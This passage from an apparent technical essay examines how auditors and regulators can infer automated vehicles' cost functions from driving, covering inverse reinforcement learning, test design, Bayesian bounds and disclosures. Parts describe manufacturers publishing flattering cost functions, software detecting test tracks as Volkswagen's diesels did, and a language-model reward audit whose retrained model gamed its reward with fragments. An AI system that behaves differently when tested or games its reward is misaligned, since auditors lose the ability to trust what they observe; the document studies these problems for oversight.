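Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a similar list for regulators to use. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist where road markings forbid overtaking. Three functions score each possible trajectory, one each for a policymaker who wants cars to stay in their lane, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. The overall score is a weighted sum of the three. Suryana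 and colleagues suggest that regulators could also infer the weights that may have led to the trajectory a car took, without access to its source code.

Working backwards from observed driving gives a region of weights, as in Geisslinger's survey. The regions are large because there are only four candidate trajectories. Any error in the three functions also carries over into the inferred weights. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap to the cyclist scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, partly because the cyclist's function includes the discomfort of having a car close behind for a long time. A regulator who left out that discomfort would calculate different scores and might well reach a different verdict about the same car.

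The overall score also includes a balance factor, which is low when one party has much more weight than the others. This factor multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number, so unless it is zero, it cannot change which trajectory scores best. This is the ambiguity of scale from the opening section, and it means an observer cannot tell from a car's choice whether its designers included such a factor.

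### A flattering cost that fits equally well

If several cost functions fit the same driving, a manufacturer can choose which one to show the public. Suppose critics say that the car with weights of 9 to 1 in favour of braking endangers cyclists. Its maker could publish a cost function with weights of 1 to 9, and every recording in which the tyres had enough grip would match it exactly.

A subtler version is possible with the jerk-controlled car. Even if its engineers put no weight on relative speed, its maker could publish a weight as high as 6.46 and adjust a cross term to compensate. The published cost would make the car appear to put a high priority on matching the speed of the traffic around it. No recording made under the original conditions could refute that cost, so an auditor who checked only the quality of the fit would have to approve it.

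The maker's freedom to publish a flattering cost is limited. It has to choose from the costs that fit, so it cannot claim a different value for any quantity on which they all agree. A published cost also yields predictions about new situations. If the maker had published weights of 1 to 9, an emergency in which its car braked at 0.89 and steered at 0.46 would count against them. The maker could still argue that the software had underestimated the danger to the cyclist, since a wrong prediction by the software can have the same effect as a low weight.

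Even an honest team that has inherited a neural network might fit a cost function to the network's behaviour and publish the version that looks most reasonable.

### Judging conduct instead of cost

Perhaps auditors should measure how much risk a vehicle imposes on each group of road users, rather than try to identify its true cost function. The public is owed safe driving, and two cost functions that lead to the same driving in every situation impose the same risks on the same people. It is hard to see what a cyclist would gain from knowing which one the car uses. Auditors could also measure these risks for any vehicle, including one controlled by a neural network that doesn't minimise a cost function.

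This argument is strong and resolves most of the ambiguity in this section. Geisslinger's results show what such an audit might report. The column for vulnerable road users shows an important difference between the selfish planner and the one with survey weights, which is visible without inferring any weights.

Serious injuries are rare, which makes it hard to compare fleets. Suppose one fleet injures cyclists at twice the rate of another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs enough driving to expect about 23 injuries in the safer fleet and 46 in the other. If the safer fleet injures one cyclist every ten million kilometres, each fleet has to cover some 230 million kilometres. If a fleet received a major software update during that time, its figures would combine results from different versions of the controller.

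Auditors can avoid the wait by estimating risk from near misses or predicted collisions, but their conclusions then depend on their risk model. In the 2022 simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, with equal weights, the ethical planner exposed other road users to clearly lower calculated risks than the selfish one, but the harm they suffered in collisions was similar under both. The researchers attribute such discrepancies to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. In the dissertation, the automated car had the lowest calculated risks under the Bayes, equality and maximin planners but suffered the most harm, mainly because it could also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road.

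Observed driving also covers only the situations that have occurred. The cars with weights of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 would get identical reports until one of them reached the limit of its grip. To predict what they will do then, an auditor needs to either test that situation or know something about how the software decides.

Some legal questions may also require the vehicle's own cost. Courts in the United States often assess negligence with the Hand formula, under which an actor may be liable for not taking a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose calculating this burden for an automated vehicle as the reward it expected from what it did minus the reward it would have got from acting reasonably.

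In one example, a child runs into a quiet street after a ball. The vehicle assigned a cost of 9,000 to its own plan, and reasonable driving would have had a cost of 37,000, so the burden of driving reasonably is the difference, 28,000. The expected loss is far higher, at 1,162,965, so the vehicle should have slowed down. On a busy motorway, where an abrupt stop could cause a pile-up, the burden is 1,878,000. This exceeds the expected loss of 868,190, so the vehicle is not responsible under the formula.

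The calculation makes sense only if the vehicle's costs are in the same unit as the loss. Multiplying the cost function by 42 would not change how the vehicle drives, but it would raise the burden in the quiet street to 1,176,000 and reverse the verdict. Dividing it by 3 instead would reverse the verdict on the motorway. Someone would first have to establish how much money one unit of the vehicle's cost is worth, which cannot be inferred from its driving.

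### What regulators ask for

Official demands mostly concern how automated vehicles behave, though some also concern how they are designed. A European Commission expert group reported on the ethics of these vehicles in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group wanted vulnerable road users to be protected to a similar level as others and recommended using "shared ethical principles" in managing risk.

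Observers can measure levels of protection, at least in principle, but they can much less easily tell whether a vehicle applies shared principles. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner that used only the Bayes principle caused almost the same harm to each group as the one that combined three principles. A manufacturer that used a single principle could therefore show much the same results as one that had followed the recommendation.

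A United Nations framework document from the same period, which Geisslinger and colleagues also quote, requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". This requirement constrains outcomes, but it does not specify how much risk is tolerable or whether the limit applies to total risk or to each person's risk.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is planning a rule based on tests of behaviour. The rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, describes tests of "behavioral competencies" that are to be objective, practicable and repeatable, along with measures to predict and track safety outcomes. It does not mention cost functions. The first step, a request for public comment, was scheduled for October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*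 (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

This kind of certainty is a reason to prefer tests with a clear pass mark to disputes about inferred weights. How much the tests reveal depends on the situations they include. All three cars in the grip example would pass separate tests of braking and steering, but a test that required both at once on a slippery surface would tell them apart.

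A current investigation shows what a regulator can learn from driving behaviour alone. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating the software of all affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The agency later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

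On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles. It was possible to see that passing a stopped school bus was unacceptable, and that the problem had continued, without knowing Waymo's cost function. But the agency also has to establish why. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the original defect could make vehicles pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. To an outside observer, that behaviour could result from failing to recognise the stop arm, from wrongly predicting that the bus was about to leave, or from a cost of waiting that eventually outweighed the penalty for passing. Each cause would need a different repair, so the agency is examining what caused the later incidents as well as whether the remedy was adequate. By mid-November it had not reached a finding.

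## Tests and disclosures that reduce the ambiguity

An auditor who only watches a car in traffic is limited to the situations that arise there. On a test track or in a simulator, the auditor can choose the situations. A manufacturer can also disclose records that can't be obtained by watching the car.

### Choosing the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who designs the environments in which an agent acts. The agent moves among d states and always acts optimally for an unknown reward that depends only on the state it reaches. For each experiment, the observer decides where every action leads and then learns what the agent would do in every state.

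Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment. They prove that this happens only if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Two rewards that are not equivalent would lead to different behaviour in some environment. In practice, an agent with a constant reward is an exception, because it may do anything and so can imitate any other agent.

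Cao and colleagues needed only two suitable environments because their agent chose actions at random, with probabilities that showed how much better one action was than another. Amin and Singh's agent showed only which action was best, so the observer needed more experiments.

To find the most rewarding state, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. One experiment covers all the pairs and eliminates half the states, so 1,000 states take ten experiments. The observer finds the least rewarding state the same way, in another ten. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 - α. An agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 values the state at 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). By halving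 the range of α each time, the observer finds all the values to within 0.01 in seven experiments. The total is 27, and it grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

No test track can send a car from any state to any other with chosen probabilities. The method also assumes that the agent knows the odds of each gamble, but a car acts on its own predictions. Because the method treats reward as depending only on the state, it cannot detect a reward for braking itself.

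Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer with a fixed list of environments. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining candidate rewards. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward stayed above 5. After 25 mazes chosen by an approximate version of the algorithm, that error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

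In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose as the next environment the one in which the best compromise between the remaining rewards would lose most, on average, compared with knowing the true reward. They prove that if no available environment produces any loss, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in all the available environments. For the following car, not knowing the free cross term c would cause no loss in tests with different loads and drag. The auditor would not learn c, but would not need it to predict the car's driving in those tests.

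### Driving tests that force a trade-off

More recordings of normal driving soon stop helping, because once the auditor has seen how a linear control law responds in enough states, its responses in all the others can be calculated. A useful test has to push the car to a limit, as in the grip example, or make it choose between distinct manoeuvres.

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes an everyday choice of this kind, much like Suryana and colleagues' example of a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. An auditor could turn this into a measurement by having the car choose between passing now with one metre of clearance and waiting t seconds for a gap that lets it pass with plenty of room. If the auditor starts with a range of 0 to 4 seconds and halves it with each test, five tests are enough to find, to within 0.125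 seconds, the value of t at which the car switches from waiting to passing now. The wait has to fit inside the car's planning horizon, because the planner cannot account for a delay beyond it.

If the switch comes at 2 seconds for a cyclist and 1 second for a pedestrian at the roadside, the car treats passing close to the cyclist as twice as bad. Because both are measured in seconds of delay, the auditor can compare two road users who never appear in the same test. The comparison still doesn't separate the car's weights from its predictions, because the car may predict that cyclists swerve twice as often.

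If the car waits even in the longest test, the auditor learns only that it penalises a close pass at least as much as 4 seconds of delay. The car might have a strict rule against close passes or just a high penalty for them, and no finite set of tests can confirm a strict rule.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to produce many such conflicts in simulation. It formalises 19 objectives, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the correct side of the road, and arranges them by priority. Each scenario is a short program with ranges for speeds, distances and other settings, so the auditor can vary one setting at a time.

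Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they conclude that it put passenger comfort above staying on its own side of the road. The car would also have swerved if its software had misclassified the puddle as a solid obstacle. Repeating the scene with puddles of different sizes, and then with a real obstacle, could separate these explanations.

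### Unsafe tests and recognisable tests

The most informative tests are often too dangerous to stage with people. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) instead simulates an automated vehicle responding to another vehicle that follows a set path. The study sorts the outcomes by how close the vehicles came to colliding and treats near-crashes as the boundary of the automated vehicle's safe performance. Near that boundary, the automated vehicle can no longer satisfy every objective, so its trade-offs should be easiest to see there. The simulation doesn't capture how a real driver in the other vehicle might also brake or swerve.

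Simulation also misses rare situations that nobody thought to include, and its results depend on how accurately it models the car. If cyclists are easier to detect with the simulated cameras than with real ones, the auditor may conclude that the car gives cyclists' safety more weight than its behaviour on the road would suggest.

A car may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran their full pollution controls only then. Driving software could also detect a test track. Even without any intent to cheat, a network trained on city streets might respond differently to a foam cyclist than to a real one. An auditor can compare the car's gains on the track with its gains on public roads. If they differ, the track results may not show how the car drives on the road. Matching gains are only weak evidence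 that they do, because the software might treat only the extreme tests differently.

### A distribution over rewards

Several cost functions may fit the observed behaviour even after good tests, but an auditor can report how plausible each one is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior, which gives every possible cost function a probability before any observation. It then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability that a controller with that cost function would have acted as observed. Rescaling these products so that they add up to one gives the posterior.

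Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the approach to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The main obstacle has been computation, because each candidate reward requires solving a new planning problem. Faster approximations can misstate the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues tested this in 100 small simulated worlds, using intervals that should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. Their own method's intervals contained it 90 per cent of the time, while those from an earlier fast method contained it only 52 per cent of the time. The true rewards in these worlds followed a bell curve that the researchers had chosen, whereas nobody knows what distribution a manufacturer's weights come from.

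The prior matters because more data may never override it. In the car-following example, suppose R = 1 and the gap weight is known to be 1. The auditor initially allows any weight on closing speed up to 8 and treats all values of c that avoid negative penalties as equally likely, so c can be anywhere from -2.83 to 2.83. Recorded driving then shows that the weight on closing speed is 2, which narrows the range for c to between -1.41 and 1.41.

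The driving narrowed the posterior for c only indirectly. It gave evidence about the closing-speed weight, which limits c because negative penalties are not allowed. Every value of c in the remaining range makes the recorded driving equally likely, so the posterior stays flat there, however long the recording. If the prior had favoured values near zero, the posterior would too.

Throughout statistics, when data cannot fully identify a quantity, conclusions about it still depend on the prior. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) splits the prior into a prior on the quantities the data identify and a conditional prior on the rest, given those quantities. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, in the limit, the data determine only the region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities inside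 it. By contrast, *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) notes that enough data often make the prior's influence negligible when a quantity is identified.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Their main experiments compare a model before and after training that discourages toxic text. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied the reward for that training, so the researchers knew the true reward. The audit has three stages:

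- It infers a posterior over rewards from pairs of completions, treating the trained model's answer to each prompt as preferred to the original model's. The reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero.
- It checks the posterior by adding the data in five rounds, measuring how much the posterior shrinks, and testing whether its uncertainty rises for unusual text.
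- It retrains the original model on the average inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true one.

For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer in 75 per cent of pairs. For a model with eight billion parameters, the figure was 77 per cent. In a separate test on helpfulness, it was 73 per cent for both models. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some texts, the variance of the inferred reward identified those texts with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard toxicity measure scored 0.55 to 0.58.

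Retrained on the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retrained on the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The later result is good evidence that the inferred reward works for that model and kind of prompt, but any reward that is equivalent under those conditions would pass the same test.

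The researchers measure how much the posterior shrinks using the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which reflects its volume. The log-determinant was -196 with one round of inference and -897 with five, while accuracy on pairs was about the same. This drop does not establish their conclusion that the updates effectively eliminate non-identifiability, because the volume can shrink sharply even if the posterior stays as wide as before in one direction.

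Their approximation also treats the uncertainties of the weights as independent, which can hide an ambiguity completely. For example, if two features always change together, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data are 200 times as informative as the prior about that sum, the exact posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, but the best approximation with independent weights gives 0.10. More data would shrink the 0.10 towards zero, although the difference between the weights would remain as uncertain as it was under the prior.

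Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds. So if both runs used the same pairs, the gap between -196 and -897 comes from the approximation.

A car auditor could use the same three stages, for instance by comparing the software before and after an update. But the auditor could not make the final comparison, the most convincing part of the study, without knowing the true reward.

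### Bounds over every consistent cost

A different approach avoids the prior altogether. The auditor picks a quantity of interest, calculates it for every cost that fits, and reports the lowest and highest values. For the following car, with gains of (1, 2), R = 1 and no negative penalties, this gives:

| Quantity | Range over all consistent costs |
|---|---|
| Weight on closing speed | exactly 2 |
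| Cross weight c | -1.41 to 1.41 |
| Extra cost of reacting one second late to a one-metre error | exactly 1 |
| Total cost when starting one metre too close at matched speed | 0.59 to 3.41 |

Bounds can settle some comparisons even when c is unknown. A car at the right gap but closing at v m/s has a remaining cost of 2v². Above 1.31 m/s, this exceeds 3.41, the upper bound on the remaining cost of being one metre too close at matched speed, so closing is worse under every consistent cost function. Below 0.54 m/s, it is better under every consistent cost function. Between those speeds the ranking depends on c, and the auditor should report that the observed driving does not determine it.

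Lazzati and Metelli (2025) generalise this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each question, they choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error across all rewards consistent with the data, and they call that error the uninformativeness of the data for the question. When the answer is a single number, the best choice is the midpoint of the range of values those rewards allow, and the uninformativeness is half the width of that range. The same recording therefore has an uninformativeness of 1.41 for c and zero for the cost of reacting late.

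Measurement error widens the bounds slightly. If the auditor knows each gain only to within 0.02, c could lie between about -1.46 and 1.46. More driving can narrow this range to between -1.41 and 1.41, but no further. The bounds also depend on which cost functions the auditor allows, and c has no bounds if the cost function may contain negative penalties.

Wide bounds are less satisfying than a single estimate, but a manufacturer that thinks the extremes are implausible can supply evidence to rule them out.

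### Choosing one reward to represent the rest

Some uses, such as planning a route, require a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli divide the methods for choosing one into those that pick any consistent reward, those that guard against the worst one and those that take an average. They propose an average called the reward centroid. If the controller always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the action it takes in each state it visits and 0 for every other action there. Under the entropy rule, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability.

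These are the rewards from earlier sections that fit any behaviour without explaining it. Averaging over so many possible rewards leaves only what the controller did. In the paper's simulations, planning with the centroid produced policies that tried to repeat the original actions, even in a new environment where the movement commands had the opposite effect. For the loaded following car, a centroid that covered every state would predict the old control law, even if the car's planner had computed a new one for the load.

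Lazzati and Metelli use their prior only as a mathematical device and do not claim that the true reward came from it. An auditor who published a centroid as a car's priorities would be claiming much more than they do. The other paper shows that the reward with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the observed behaviour.

### What a manufacturer could disclose

The most direct remedy is to ask for the cost function. A written cost function specifies c for the following car, r1/r2 for the car with separate braking and steering, and the list of features. It is not enough to determine how the car will drive. Because a flattering cost function can fit the same driving, the auditor also has to check that the car uses the published one.

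Planner logs make that check possible if they include the manoeuvres the planner rejected. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), for example, the planner scores each feasible candidate on objectives such as progress, comfort and the risk involving each nearby road user. If a log contained these scores and the total for each candidate, an auditor could solve for fixed weights, provided the log covered at least as many sufficiently different candidates as weights.

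Suppose the car with separate controls considers two plans, one that briefly brakes one unit too little and another that steers one unit too little for equally long. If r1/r2 is 9, the first plan's total exceeds the best plan's by nine times as much as the second plan's does. Logged totals therefore reveal the ratio during ordinary driving, without an emergency at the limit of grip. A log with only the ranking is less precise but still useful. If braking one unit too little ranks worse than steering 2.9 units too little but better than steering 3.1 units too little, the ratio lies between 8.4 and 9.6.

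The free cross term is harder to detect because it adds the same amount to every plan that starts in the same state and ends at zero error. That amount cancels when one plan's total is subtracted from another's, so c can be inferred only from the totals themselves. A manufacturer that removed this constant before handing over the log would remove the only evidence about c.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data by asking which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. In the later version by Skalse and Abate, one source is less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does, and at least one more pair. An auditor can work out a ranking of plans from their full scores, and the chosen plan from the ranking, so full scores are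 never more ambiguous than a ranking, and a ranking is never more ambiguous than the chosen plan.

With access to the prediction model, an auditor can distinguish a high weight on collisions from a high predicted probability of collision. The auditor can also compare the predictions with what happens. If the software predicts a 2 per cent chance of swerving for each of 10,000 cyclists, and 100 swerve, it overestimates the risk by a factor of two. Collisions are too rare to check this way, so the auditor would still have to rely largely on the model for their probabilities.

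| Disclosed | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cost | features and weights | predictions, hard limits, length of plan, solver |
| Candidates with total scores | trade-offs that the driving never showed | weights on features that never varied, and beliefs built into the scores |
| Prediction model | whether caution comes from a high probability or a high weight | the weights themselves |

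With all three and the planner's code, an auditor could feed recorded sensor data back into the software and check whether it reproduces the logged scores and plans.

When a single network turns sensor data into controls, there may be no written cost function, list of candidates or separate prediction to disclose. If the network was trained with a reward, that reward shows only what the engineers encouraged.

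Access to the network still allows experiments that are impossible on the road. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) adds road users one at a time to an empty scene and measures how far each one shifts the planned path. Removing them one at a time from the full scene could mislead, because if two pedestrians each force the car to stop, it will still stop when only one is removed. The experiment also works on a network that outputs a path. It shows which road users affect the driving, but not whether a cyclist matters because of a predicted risk, a learned habit or something like a cost weight.

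*CausalDriveBench* (2026) uses altered versions of recorded scenes to test networks that combine images, language and driving actions. Its reference paths come from simulation, because the recordings don't show what the human driver would have done in the altered scene. An auditor who alters a scene can record what the network does, but has no recorded human response to compare it with.

Some networks output a probability for each possible manoeuvre, which resembles a log of rejected candidates. If the network followed the entropy rule, these probabilities would determine its reward except for one free number per state. In a network trained by imitation, they may show only how often human drivers chose each manoeuvre. An auditor could then know how the network responds to every scene in the simulator and still have no fact about the software that identifies one cost function as its own.
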